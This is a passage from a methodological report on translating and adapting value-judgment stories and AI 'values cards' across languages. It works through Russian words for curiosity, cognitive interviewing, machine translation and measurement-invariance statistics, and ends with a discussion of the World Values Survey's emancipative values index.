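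Team translation becomes expensive when a study covers many languages. The European Social Survey translates into every language that at least 5% of a country's population speak as their first. In India, that rule would require Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil, and by the 2011 census nearly 30% of the population would still have no translation in their first language. In the crossed design with six countries and one language each, each of the 24 stories must be translated into five other languages, which means 240 drafts if two translators each draft every text.

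Few people can translate directly from Yoruba into Japanese, so translators would put many stories into English first. Any distinction that English lacks could be lost in that step. Whoever writes a story should therefore add notes for the translators on what the important words mean.

### A values card in Russian

Klingefjord and colleagues print a values card called "Igniting Curiosity", which begins "ChatGPT should aim to spark genuine curiosity in the user". Russian has two common words for curiosity, which Nosenko and Savina (2025) compared in *National and cultural specificity of lexemes with the semantics 'curiosity'*, using dictionaries and large collections of texts. *Lyuboznatel'nost'* usually means a healthy thirst for knowledge. *Lyubopytstvo* can mean the same, but it often suggests prying. In a Russian proverb, curious Varvara has her nose torn off at the market, and a travel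 writer whom Nosenko and Savina quote insists that his curiosity is the healthy kind.

If the first translator writes *lyubopytstvo*, the word that a bilingual dictionary is likely to offer, and the second translates it back as "curiosity", the English versions match and the sentence passes. The sentence could even fail because the first translator chose the better word, *lyuboznatel'nost'*, and the second rendered it as "inquisitiveness". Both outcomes are realistic. In the parallel texts that Nosenko and Savina examined, "curious" was the English counterpart of the adjective from *lyubopytstvo* in 183 of 482 passages and of the adjective from *lyuboznatel'nost'* in 9 of 33.

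In a team translation, the two translators might well choose different words, and the reviewer would ask which one fits the rest of the card. The card mentions eyes that light up with interest and chances to guide people towards their passions. Someone might then suggest a third option, *zhivoy interes*.

| Russian wording | Likely back-translation | What a reader may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
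| *lyubopytstvo* | curiosity | Interest in anything, including other people's business |
| *lyuboznatel'nost'* | curiosity or inquisitiveness | A thirst for knowledge |
| *zhivoy interes* | lively interest | Enthusiasm, with or without questions |

The team would probably choose *lyuboznatel'nost'*. In the pretest, it could ask a few Russians to describe a boy with this quality. If several describe a bookworm rather than a child whose eyes light up, the team should reconsider the word. The team could still choose wrongly if both translators wrote *lyubopytstvo* and nobody questioned it, which is one reason to use two translators who differ in age and region.

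*Lyubopytstvo*, a Russian word for curiosity, might put off some readers, though it is hard to say how many. *The Study of Explicit and Implicit Representations of Curiosity* (Avanesyan and Bashmakova, 2017) found that people described it as improper to show but pleasant to feel. Even a modest effect would matter. Suppose that, with a good translation, 70% of Russians say "wiser" to the story about moving to curiosity and 30% to the reversed one. If the unfavourable word changes these figures to 59% and 41%, the directional score (the first figure minus the second) falls from 40 to 18, and the team reports a cultural difference that came from the translation. The score partly corrects for a poor translation of "wiser", which affects both stories in much the same way. It can't correct for a poor word for one of the two values, because that moves the figures in opposite directions, as a real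 preference would.

The Italian word *curioso* covers both the love of learning and the love of gossip. Translators would have to write something like "desire to learn", which makes the card narrower than the American one. The English word "discipline" is also ambiguous, since it can mean self-control or the punishment of a child. The story is about self-control, and Russian translators would have to decide whether to make that explicit.

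It is better to find such problems while the English text can still change. Dorer (2011), in *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)*, describes how Swiss and Polish teams translated draft questions into French and Polish to show the English authors where the wording would cause trouble. A value-upgrade team could do the same and replace "curiosity" with "eagerness to learn" in every language, including English. Americans would then have to judge the new wording too, because their original verdict was about curiosity.

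Grammar can also add information. In English, "I used to believe" doesn't show whether the narrator is a man or a woman, but in Russian, Polish or Hindi the verb does. The European Social Survey's Human Values Scale, described in *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025), makes sex explicit by writing "her" or "him" in its short portraits of people. A value-upgrade study could write a male and a female version of each story and assign them at random in every country. The English versions could use a name or a pronoun to make the narrator's sex equally clear.

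### Replacing a scenario

Translation keeps the content of a text, while adaptation changes some of it so that the text still serves its purpose. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, cites a scheme with nine levels of adaptation, from literal translation to questions developed within the culture. The review gives the example of "talkative", which personality tests use as a sign of extraversion but which can sound like a criticism in Portuguese, Samoan or German. Naming a situation in which the person is talkative can make the question comparable across languages.

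Some adaptations to the American scenarios would do little harm. Where few families own a computer, the boy who spends all his time at the computer could spend it on a phone. A Chinese card could replace ChatGPT with a chatbot available in China.

The question about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol needs a bigger change, because most Nigerians have no stake in the event. The team should first write down the moral problem: a user asks for a fact about political violence in their own country, the public disagrees about what happened, and any answer will seem to take a side. Brazil has a close match in the events of 8 January 2023, when supporters of the defeated president Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The shooting at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos in October 2020 is a weaker match for Nigeria. Soldiers fired on protesters there,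 so a Nigerian who values order and an American who values order might want the chatbot to do different things.

Translating the scenario about a Christian girl considering an abortion word for word can change the moral problem. In Nigeria, where nearly half the population is Christian, the sentence needs no change, but the law allows abortion only to save the woman's life, so a chatbot that leaves the choice to her may be helping her break the law. In Indonesia, the girl would have to be Muslim for most participants to recognise her situation, and Muslim scholars disagree about abortion early in pregnancy. The word "girl" is also hard to translate into Russian, because translators have to choose between *devochka*, a child, and *devushka*, a young woman.

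When the scenarios differ between countries, differences in the answers may come from the events or laws described. Researchers can also show everyone the same invented scenario, such as a riot at the parliament of a fictional country. Americans and Brazilians would each respond to their own country's riot and to the fictional one. If they agree about the fictional riot but not about their own, their values probably differ less than their experiences. However, people may care less about a country that doesn't exist.

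The loss matters most in the interviews, where the scenario prompts people to say what they value. The transition stories can often stay the same, because many don't depend on the scenario. Nigerians and Americans could judge the story about astronomy in the same context, "when motivation is an issue", whatever question the interviews began with. The University of Michigan's Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines advise translators to work closely with the people who adapt the questions. Here that would stop a translator from quietly changing a story that should be identical everywhere.

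### Finding out what people understood

In a cognitive interview, a participant answers a draft question and then explains what they took it to mean and how they arrived at their answer. Lau and Nugroho describe how Gallup used this method for its 2026 questions about AI. Local interviewers talked to 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including people who had never used AI.

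Gallup first drafted an abstract definition of AI, as technology that does things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people in all four countries. The final version lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools that people in each country know. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean any AI, so a South African participant might understand a card about ChatGPT better than one about "an AI system".

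Participants also resisted a question about whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. This lets people report mixed feelings, but it also gives people who tend to say yes more chances to do so.

Four countries can't represent the more than 140 that Gallup is surveying, and Gallup plans to check during fieldwork whether its definition produces comparable answers. A value-upgrade study should hold interviews in every language it uses. If one person in ten misunderstands something in the same way, interviewing 12 randomly chosen people per language gives about a 72% chance of encountering that misunderstanding at least once. After the astronomy story, the interviewer could ask what changed for the narrator, what "wiser" means here, and whether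 the narrator might still need discipline. The last question would help the interviewer identify anyone who said "wiser" without accepting that curiosity replaces discipline.

Web probing puts similar questions to many more people. After participants make their judgment, an online survey asks a random share of them to explain it in their own words. The explanations could show, for example, that most Americans judged what the narrator had learned while most Nigerians judged how happy the narrator had become. Coders should read the explanations in the original language, since translating them first could introduce the errors they are looking for. But written explanations are often short, researchers can't ask follow-up questions, and some participants will have a chatbot write theirs.

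Neither method can fully separate the effect of a language from that of the people who speak it, but bilingual participants can help. A team could randomly assign 1,000 Indians who are fluent in Hindi and English to one language and one direction of the story, with 250 readers for each combination. If about 70% say yes to the forward story and 30% to the reversed one, the margin of error for the difference between the Hindi and English directional scores is about 11 points. A larger difference would suggest that the two texts don't mean the same thing.

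But answers from people who speak two languages well may hide a bad translation. A Russian who knows the English word "curiosity" may see *lyubopytstvo* as more positive than a Russian who doesn't. A language can also remind people of where they use it, such as English at the office and Hindi at home, so their answers could differ between languages even with a perfect translation. The team should therefore ask bilingual participants to explain their answers too.

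### Machine translation

There is little evidence on how well current language models translate questions about values, although projects such as Global Dialogues already rely on machine translation. Wu and Piper's readers drew similar morals from machine-translated plot summaries, which suggests that the gist of a story usually survives. However, a moral drawn from a whole plot may not change when translation gives one word an unpleasant overtone.

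The website that published Nosenko and Savina's article, which is about the difference between two Russian words, provides an automatic English translation. The translation repeatedly renders both words as "curiosity", so one sentence describes an opposition between curiosity and curiosity. It also turns Varvara from the proverb into "a curious Barbarian". The site doesn't name the program. A current model would probably keep the two words apart if someone told it that they mattered, but in a values study nobody may know in advance which words matter.

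Machine back-translation won't reveal a poor word choice, since a program that translates "curiosity" as *lyubopytstvo* will readily translate it back. A model is more useful inside a translation team. Experts have begun to study this, and the German social science institute GESIS lists a 2024 article by Diana Zavala-Rojas and colleagues on machine translation with human correction within TRAPD. For a value-upgrade study, a model could supply a third draft and list what each candidate word might suggest to readers of different ages or regions. The human translators should finish their own drafts before seeing the model's work, because people who start from a fluent text may not look for alternatives.

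### Deciding when two cards express the same value

If people in several countries write their own cards, the team has to decide which cards to group together. Klingefjord and colleagues used software to find similar cards by comparing what a person following each card would attend to, ignoring the titles. A language model then applied four criteria. People following either card would have to pay attention to exactly the same things. The person who wrote one card would have to feel that the other fully captured what they cared about. Both cards had to be about equally detailed, and their writers would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight.

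These criteria are strict, but the trial used them only in English. Across languages, the software can merge cards that differ, so that a local value is counted as an American one. It can also separate cards that mean the same thing, which makes the countries seem to have less in common than they do and makes one upgrade between shared values look like two unrelated local upgrades.

Dictionaries are a poor guide to translating value words. Anna Gladkova's 2010 study, whose abstract appears in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Russian*, found significant differences between "sympathy", "compassion" and "empathy" and the Russian words that translators use for them. Values cards partly avoid this problem because they describe what a person attends to. "Notice when someone is in pain and stay with them" is easier to translate accurately than "empathy". But cards often contain value words too.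 For example, one line on the curiosity card says to look for signs of "genuine curiosity".

Matching cards in pairs can also merge different values. An Italian card about *curiosità* might reasonably match a Russian card about *lyubopytstvo* and another about *lyuboznatel'nost'*. If the software then groups all three, it merges two values that some Russians regard as opposites. A new card should therefore have to match every card already in the group, not only the most similar one.

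The people who wrote the cards are the best judges of a proposed match. A Russian author could read a careful translation of the American card and say whether it fully captures what they care about, the American author could do the same with the Russian card, and both would have to agree. The team could also give bilingual readers a few situations and ask what a follower of each card would do. If a boy keeps asking why the neighbours are shouting, a mother following a card about *lyubopytstvo* might encourage him, while one following a card about *lyuboznatel'nost'* might offer him a book about volcanoes.

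Some pairs of cards will remain doubtful, so the team should build the moral graph twice, once with those cards merged and once with them separate. If the winning value changes, the result depends on a translation decision, and the team should publish both versions.

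## Testing whether the judgments measure the same thing in each country

Interviews can show that some Nigerians misread a story, but not how much this changed the answers of 1,000 people. Survey statisticians estimate that from the answers. Suppose Nigerians and Americans judge six transition stories about similar changes of value. If Nigerians say yes to five about as often as Americans do, but much less often to the sixth, the sixth story probably works differently in Nigeria. To turn this idea into a test, statisticians need a model of how a person decides whether to say yes.

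### A model of the answers

In this example, all six stories describe a move from obedience to autonomy. A daughter stops letting her parents choose her degree, a nurse starts to question a senior doctor's instructions, a young man turns down the wife his family has picked, and so on. Some readers will generally see such moves as a gain in wisdom and others won't. The latent trait is how strongly a reader leans towards autonomy. Researchers can't observe it directly, but it should affect the reader's answers to all six stories.

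As in the earlier calculation with reversed stories, each reader forms an inner impression of how much the narrator gained and says yes if it passes a certain point. For story $j$ in country $g$, the chance of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(\lambda_{jg}\,\eta - \tau_{jg})$$

where $\eta$ is the reader's trait and $\Phi$, as before, gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. The threshold $\tau_{jg}$ is how much of the trait a reader needs before saying yes. D’Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, use a version of this model that also covers questions with several ordered answers.

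With a loading of 1 and a threshold of 0, a reader whose trait is 1 has an 84% chance of saying yes, and a reader whose trait is −1 has a 16% chance. If the loading is 0.3, the chances are 62% and 38%, so we learn much less about the reader from the answer.

Measurement invariance means that each story has the same loading and threshold in every country. Suppose instead that two countries have different thresholds, although everyone in both has a trait of 0.3 and the loading is 1. In one country the threshold is 0, and $\Phi(0.3)$, or 62%, say yes. In the other the threshold is 0.5, perhaps because the local word for "wiser" is more demanding, and only $\Phi(-0.2)$, or 42%, say yes. The majority rule draws the edge only in the first country, even though people in both have the same attitude. In practice the trait varies between people, which brings the shares closer together. If it varies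 around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1, the shares are 58% and 44%, and the majority rule still draws the edge only in the first country.

A team that has only the 42% figure cannot tell why it is low. It could come from a trait of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.5, or from a trait of −0.2 with a threshold of 0. Answers to other stories about the same trait can help separate the two explanations.

The model allows only two answers, so the team has to decide in advance what to do with "not sure". The simplest choice is to count it as not saying yes, then repeat the analysis without those answers. Treating it as a middle answer would be risky, because it can mean several different things.

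### Three levels of invariance

Researchers usually distinguish three levels, each of which includes the one before it. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out which comparisons each level permits:

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which stories depend on the trait | Nothing yet |
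| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the thresholds | The average trait in each country |

If the nurse's story depends on the trait in the United States but not in Japan, perhaps because Japanese readers see it as a story about patient safety, the set fails at the configural level. If the set passes at the metric level, a team could test whether each extra decade of age lowers support for autonomy by as much in Brazil as in the United States. The team still couldn't tell which country supports autonomy more, because a higher threshold in one of them would look like weaker support. That comparison requires invariance at the scalar level, which means that any difference between the countries' averages is not a product of the measurement.

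Yes-or-no answers complicate these steps because the inner impression has no natural unit. If the loading, the threshold and the random part of the impression all double, every reader's chance of saying yes stays the same. So a team can only estimate loadings relative to the size of the random part. Suppose the nurse's story has the same loading in Nigeria and the United States, but the random part is twice as large in Nigeria because fewer people there are used to surveys. The estimated Nigerian loading will then be half the American one.

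If the team lets the randomness differ between countries and leaves the thresholds free, it can always make the loadings equal without worsening the fit, so requiring equal loadings tests nothing. *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale in Adolescents*, which used yes-or-no questions, therefore skipped the metric level and went directly from configural to scalar. The team could instead assume that answers are equally random everywhere, but then more careless answering in one country would look like a lower loading.

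The scale of four answers suggested earlier, from "less wise" to "much wiser", would help because it gives each story three thresholds. Two fix the zero and the unit of the impression, which leaves the third for a test. Researchers can then test the thresholds before the loadings, as *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory (MHI-5)* did when comparing German men and women. The software has to fix some quantities before it can estimate the others. *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance* (Wu and Estabrook, 2016) shows that, with ordered answers, different choices about what to fix can lead to different conclusions about invariance. A team should therefore write down its choices before it sees the data.

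### Fit indices and their cutoffs

The standard test is a multigroup factor analysis. The team first fits the model to all countries at once, letting each country have its own loadings and thresholds. If this configural model fits well, the team requires the loadings and thresholds to be equal across countries and checks how much worse the fit gets.

The traditional measure of fit is chi-square, which grows with the gap between the model's predictions and the actual answers. In large samples a chi-square test rejects equality even when the differences are trivial. Most researchers therefore rely on indices calculated from chi-square. One of them, the comparative fit index, is

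$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

Here $df$, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the value chi-square would have if the model were correct. The terms with a zero belong to a baseline model in which the answers to different stories are unrelated. If chi-square exceeds its degrees of freedom by 2,000 in the baseline model and by 40 in the configural model, CFI is 0.98. If requiring equal loadings and thresholds across countries raises the excess from 40 to 70, CFI falls to 0.965. The other common index, RMSEA, measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower values are better.

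By the usual standards, a model fits well if CFI is above 0.95 and RMSEA is below 0.05, though many researchers accept 0.90 and 0.08. When researchers test a stricter level of invariance, they commonly allow CFI to fall by up to 0.01 and RMSEA to rise by up to 0.015, though some allow RMSEA to rise by only 0.01. The 0.015 fall in CFI in the example would count against invariance.

Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, points out that these limits come mostly from simulations with two groups. He summarises later simulations by Rutkowski and Svetina with 10 and 20 groups. For the estimation method statisticians recommend for yes-or-no and other categorical answers, they concluded that thresholds differ if CFI falls by more than 0.004 and RMSEA rises by more than 0.01. So a fall of 0.008 in CFI would be acceptable by the usual limit but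 twice the stricter one. They also found that the chi-square test often rejected invariance in data they had generated to be fully invariant.

Sokolov's own simulations had 10, 30 or 50 countries and four questions with four answers each. In some of them, one or two pairs of questions had something in common besides the trait. This could easily happen with transition stories, for example if the same author wrote two of them and gave both narrators a wise grandmother. In those simulations, the RMSEA of the configural model was always near or above 0.05, although all the questions measured the same trait in every country. With two such pairs and 10 countries, CFI fell to 0.95 for a model with equal loadings and thresholds, even when the true loadings and thresholds were equal. CFI could usually distinguish large differences between countries from none, but it sometimes missed small ones.

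The number of questions also affects how well these tests work. D'Urso and colleagues simulated two groups with identical loadings and thresholds. With only five questions, the usual limit for RMSEA wrongly indicated unequal loadings more than 10% of the time. The limit for CFI did so only when each group also had just 250 people. A value-upgrade study with six stories would be much closer in length to the five-question scale than to the 25-question scale in the simulations.

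Researchers can instead work out limits for their own study. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* provides software that derives limits by simulating data from the researcher's own model. It covers only two groups, so a team with eight countries would have to write its own version. The team would generate many datasets in which nothing differs between countries, and many in which, for example, one story's threshold is 0.5 higher in two countries. It would then choose the limit that most reliably separates the two kinds of dataset. If no limit separates them well, the study is too small to detect a difference that could change the majority verdict.

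### When some stories differ

Surveys that cover many countries rarely achieve full scalar invariance. Researchers often fall back on partial invariance, in which at least two stories have equal loadings and thresholds in every country and the others may vary. The stable stories serve as anchors that put the countries' scores on a common scale. Leitgöb and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether two anchors are enough, though a detailed recent simulation found that partial invariance worked well under various conditions.

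It is hard to know which stories are the anchors. Suppose three of the six stories have the same threshold in Nigeria and the United States, the other three have a threshold 0.5 higher in Nigeria, and the average trait is the same in both countries. If all the loadings are 1, the answers would be exactly the same if the average trait were 0.5 lower in Nigeria, the second three stories had equal thresholds, and the first three had a threshold 0.5 lower in Nigeria. Nigerians support autonomy as much as Americans do in the first version, but less in the second. No fit index can distinguish the two versions, because they predict the same answers.

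The alignment method automates the choice. It keeps the configural model and sets each country's average and spread on the trait so that as few loadings and thresholds as possible differ between countries. Suppose that when the model gives both countries the same average, five Nigerian thresholds are 0.4 higher than the American ones and the sixth is 0.9 higher. Alignment would put the Nigerian average 0.4 lower, which removes five of the differences and leaves one of 0.5. Using the mean of the six differences would put it 0.48 lower and leave some difference in every story.

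As a rule of thumb, alignment works if fewer than 20% of the loadings and thresholds differ. Six stories in six countries have 72 of them, so up to 14 could differ. But alignment always picks the simplest pattern, which may not be the true one. If a demanding word for "wiser" had raised all the Nigerian thresholds by 0.4, alignment would instead report weaker support for autonomy there. With yes-or-no answers, the result can also depend on which part of the inner impression the software uses as its unit. Leitgöb and colleagues say researchers still lack practical guidelines for this choice.

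Bayesian approximate invariance instead assumes that most loadings and thresholds differ a little between countries and that these differences roughly cancel out. The team specifies in advance how large it expects the differences to be. With an expected variance of 0.01, about 95% of them should be smaller than 0.2. For a story that splits a country evenly, a difference of 0.2 changes the share of yes answers by about 8 percentage points. The method estimates each country's average despite these differences.

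It works less well when a few differences are large, because the software then pulls the unusual threshold towards the others and distorts the rest to compensate. Researchers also have no agreed value for the expected variance. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend trying several and checking whether the ranking of countries changes, since it can change even among models that fit well. Both methods also work less well if the countries fall into clusters, for example if the Spanish-speaking countries share one set of thresholds and the rest share another. With at least 30 to 50 countries, a team could instead estimate how much each threshold varies across countries and look for the causes, but few value-upgrade studies will be that large.

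Finally, the team can test the stories one at a time. A story shows differential item functioning if people with the same trait but from different countries have different chances of saying yes. In the likelihood-ratio test, the team keeps all the other stories equal, lets one story's threshold or loading differ, and checks whether the answers become significantly more probable under the model. A simpler method is a logistic regression. It predicts the answer from the reader's estimated trait ($\eta$), their country ($G$, which is 0 or 1) and the product of the two:

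$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}) = \nu + \beta_1\eta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,\eta G$$

Here $\nu$ is a constant. If $\beta_2$ is not zero, the threshold differs. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the loading differs too.

This regression treats the estimated trait as exact. In simulations by D'Urso and colleagues, one common form of it flagged scales as different more than 40% of the time when nothing differed. They recommend the likelihood-ratio test for loadings and the chi-square test for thresholds. Comparing six stories in five countries with the American versions takes 30 tests, and one or two can be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The team therefore needs a stricter significance level for each test.

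### Upgrades do not automatically form a scale

All these tests assume that the stories share a trait, but most upgrades in a moral graph have no obvious trait in common. Someone who thinks curiosity is wiser than discipline won't necessarily agree with the majority about an upgrade from the abortion scenario. If a team fitted the model to all 100 edges in the American graph, a poor fit would show only that the edges reflect more than one attitude.

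The test therefore suits a set of stories that the team has good reason to think belong together, such as those about moving from obedience to autonomy. The running example, the astronomy story, may not belong in that set, because its narrator gives up self-discipline and doesn't defy anyone. The story would fit better with ones about practising an instrument, exercising or learning a language, in which the narrator moves from effort to interest. The team should choose the set before fieldwork and test it in a pilot in each country. If answers to one story hardly depend on the trait in any country, the team should leave that story out of the scale, though its upgrade may still be worth testing separately.

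The team cannot run these tests on a single upgrade, because one story gives one percentage per country, and that percentage depends on both the trait and the threshold. With four stories about the same upgrade, the team could find out whether one story works differently from the other three. But if the Russian translator uses *lyubopytstvo*, which suggests prying, for "curiosity" in all four, the thresholds shift together and the stories appear consistent.

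A team needs at least four stories to test whether they share a trait. With three stories, the model has three loadings to fit three correlations between pairs, so it nearly always fits. Four stories give six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit. Four would still leave little room for partial invariance, so six to eight is more sensible.

Each upgrade also needs a reversed story, so six upgrades require 12 stories. A person who favours autonomy should say yes to the forward stories and no to the reversed ones, so the reversed stories have negative loadings. Some people will say yes to both kinds, a habit called acquiescence. If the model leaves this habit out, it will fit badly even when the stories are sound. The team can add acquiescence as a second trait that makes a yes more likely in all 12 stories.

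Each participant could read five of the 12 stories, each about a different upgrade and in a random direction. But the team can only measure how the answers to two stories are related if the same people read both. One in six participants would read any given pair of stories about different upgrades, which is 250 people per pair if each country has 1,500 participants. With eight upgrades, each country would need 2,800 participants to get the same number per pair. Because a computer assigns the stories at random, the missing answers don't bias the results, but they do make them less precise.

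### What each claim requires

Passing an invariance test does not show that people favour autonomy. The software sets the average trait in one country, for example the United States, to zero and measures the others from there. An average of −0.2 in Nigeria means that Nigerians lean less towards autonomy than Americans do, but most Nigerians may still think autonomy is wiser. Showing which value people favour requires a scale on which zero means that the reader favours neither.

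Reversed stories help to supply it. In the earlier example, both countries have a trait of 0.3, and their thresholds are 0 and 0.5. If each country's threshold is the same for the forward and the reversed story, the reversed story gets 38% yes answers in the first country and 21% in the second. The directional scores are therefore +24 and +21, so both countries favour the same direction, even though a majority says yes to the forward story in only one of them.

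But as with *lyubopytstvo*, the score can't correct for a poor translation of one of the two values. Suppose the local word for "autonomy" suggests selfishness, which raises the forward story's threshold to 0.4 and lowers the reversed story's to −0.4. The shares become 46% and 54%, so the direction appears to reverse even though the trait is still 0.3.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Most Nigerians think that this move towards autonomy is a gain in wisdom and the opposite move is not | A meaningful zero point in Nigeria |
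| Nigerians and Americans favour the same direction | A meaningful zero point in both countries |
| Age reduces support for autonomy as much in Brazil as in the United States | Metric invariance |
| Americans favour autonomy more strongly than Nigerians do | Scalar invariance or a close approximation |

Some researchers dispute that comparisons of strength always need invariance, but a team that cannot show invariance should at least rule out the most likely distortions. Reversed stories remove only one of these. If the loading of both stories is 1 in the United States and 0.5 in Nigeria, and everyone has a trait of 0.6, the directional score is 45 points in the United States and 24 in Nigeria. Both scores have the right direction, but they differ in strength only because of the stories. If the answers are only yes or no, the claim about age also needs the scalar test in practice, because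 the team cannot test the loadings separately without assuming that answers are equally random in every country.

### A pass and a partial pass

A scale can pass tests of whether it measures the same thing in very different countries. Young, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use*, tested 12 questions about problems with water, such as not having enough to wash one's hands. They first interviewed 73 people in Bulgaria, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States about what the questions meant to them. They then analysed answers from 4,928 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda. Each question had four ordered answers, from "never" to "in almost every month of the year".

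As in the social media study, they went straight from the configural to the scalar level. CFI fell from 0.994 to 0.988 and RMSEA rose from 0.051 to 0.058, and both changes are within the usual limits. The fall in CFI is larger than the limit of 0.004 that Rutkowski and Svetina suggest, but the rise in RMSEA is smaller than their limit of 0.01, and their limits are for at least 10 groups. The configural model's RMSEA of 0.051 narrowly misses the limit of 0.05 in the paper's methods section but meets the limit of 0.06 in its tables. Comparisons of each rich country with each poorer one gave similarly acceptable results, so the evidence for scalar invariance is reasonably convincing.

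Judgments about moves from obedience to autonomy will be harder to measure than water shortages. Whether someone lacked water to wash their hands is a fact about the past year, and people in Uganda and Australia can understand the question in much the same way. But some people in Flint, Michigan, where lead had contaminated the tap water, were unsure whether to count bottled water when they said how often they had enough to drink. People could differ far more in how they understand a question about whether a daughter became wiser by ignoring her parents.

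*Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of this report. The researchers asked Chinese and American participants to think about a conflict, either their own or a friend's, and to rate how useful 21 ways of reasoning would be, such as looking for a compromise. These 21 items cover five aspects of wise reasoning. Because the researchers treated the ratings as continuous, they tested intercepts instead of thresholds. An item's intercept is the average rating it gets from people whose level of the trait is zero.

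The configural and metric models fitted acceptably in both studies that compared the countries, but the scalar models did not fit well enough until the researchers let two intercepts differ. In the first study, with 230 Chinese and 239 American participants, these were the intercepts for considering other perspectives and for viewing the conflict as an outsider would. In the second, with 189 participants from each country, they were the intercepts for intellectual humility and for the outsider's view. Only the intercept for the outsider's view differed in both studies, so the other two differences may be partly due to chance or to the particular samples.

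In the second study, Chinese participants averaged 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for Americans. Cheng and colleagues advise caution about this gap. Another reason for caution is that partial invariance allows a comparison of averages estimated from a model in which the two intercepts differ, but the researchers compared ordinary scale scores, which still include the aspects that failed the test. Both samples also came from online platforms, and the Americans were more than ten years older on average, though the analysis adjusted for age.

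Their main question was whether Americans gain more than Chinese people do from thinking about a friend's conflict instead of their own. This comparison is safer because an intercept that is higher in China raises Chinese scores for both kinds of conflict equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Comparing forward and reversed stories has the same advantage. In the first study, the gain looked larger among Americans, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

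### Telling a poor translation from a real difference

Two explanations fit what Cheng and colleagues found about the outsider's view. They had reworded several items in the Chinese version for clarity, and such changes can shift an intercept. They also cite research suggesting that Chinese people include close friends in their sense of self more than Americans do, so viewing a friend's conflict as an outsider might be a different act in China. The size of the difference in intercepts doesn't show which explanation is right.

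The same goes for transition stories. Suppose the story about the arranged marriage has a threshold 0.6 higher in India than in the United States, while the other five stories have the same thresholds in both. Perhaps the Hindi text makes the young man sound rude to his parents, or perhaps many Indians support autonomy at work and at university but see marriage as a matter for the whole family. In both cases, Indians with the same general trait as Americans would say yes to this story less often. If the text is at fault, the team should correct it. Otherwise, the higher threshold is a finding about marriage, and dropping the story to make the scale pass would remove the disagreement the study was meant to find.

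Statistics can narrow the search to a list of failed items, but someone still has to read those items and ask people what they mean. For example, *Is traditional back translation enough?*, which compares ways of translating an autism screening questionnaire, found unequal loadings between two groups and identified 20 items with especially large differences.

An experiment within India can help separate the two explanations for the marriage story. A new team of translators writes a second Hindi version that makes the young man more polite, and a computer randomly assigns each participant one of the two versions. All the readers are Indian, so a difference between the versions must come from the text. If the Indian threshold is 0.6 above the American one with the first version but only 0.1 above it with the second, the first translation probably caused most of the gap. Four hundred readers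 per version are enough to detect a change of that size, because the margin of error for the difference between the shares of yes answers is about 7 percentage points.

If the threshold stays at 0.6, a real difference becomes more likely, but both versions might still share a fault, such as a poor word for "wiser". The new version could also have changed the story, for example by making the young man ask for his parents' blessing, so that he acts less autonomously than the American narrator. The team should ask some readers of each version to explain their answers. If they say he was right to want a choice but wrong to leave his parents out of it, they probably understood the story and disagree with the Americans about marriage.

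## What to do when the test fails: lessons from the World Values Survey

If the six stories about obedience and autonomy fail the invariance test, the team has to decide what it can still report. Political scientists have argued about this for roughly a decade, mostly over one index built from World Values Survey answers. The index is relevant to the running example because parents who value imagination and not obedience score higher on it.

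### Twelve questions in one score

Christian Welzel designed the index of emancipative values to show how strongly people claim authority over their own lives and how far they grant the same to everyone else. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, describes its twelve questions, which form four components:

| Component | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Picking independence and imagination as important qualities in children, and not picking obedience |
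| Choice | Finding divorce, abortion and homosexuality acceptable |
| Equality | Disagreeing that education matters more for boys, that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders |
| Voice | Giving priority to free speech, to more say in government, and to more say at work and in the community |

All twelve answers count equally. If each runs from 0 to 1, a component is the average of its three answers, and the index is

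$$\text{EVI} = \frac{\text{autonomy} + \text{choice} + \text{equality} + \text{voice}}{4}$$

The autonomy component can be calculated from the figures for child qualities given earlier. In the United States, 56% of respondents picked independence, 30% picked imagination and 79% left out obedience, so the score is (0.56 + 0.30 + 0.79)/3 = 0.55. The score is 0.29 for Nigeria and 0.65 for China.

Welzel and Ronald Inglehart use the index to explain why countries become democratic. In their theory, economic security makes people want more freedom, and people who want more freedom press for democratic institutions. Testing this requires scores that mean the same thing in every country.

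### The tests it failed

In 2016 Alemán and Woods tested several of the survey's value scales on data from 1981 to 2014 and concluded that the scales were mostly comparable only among a few rich Western societies. Their evidence on the emancipative index was more limited than that conclusion suggests. Sokolov points out that they reported results for only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and that three of those four each consisted of a single country. They also left out one of the index's twelve questions and used two components instead of four.

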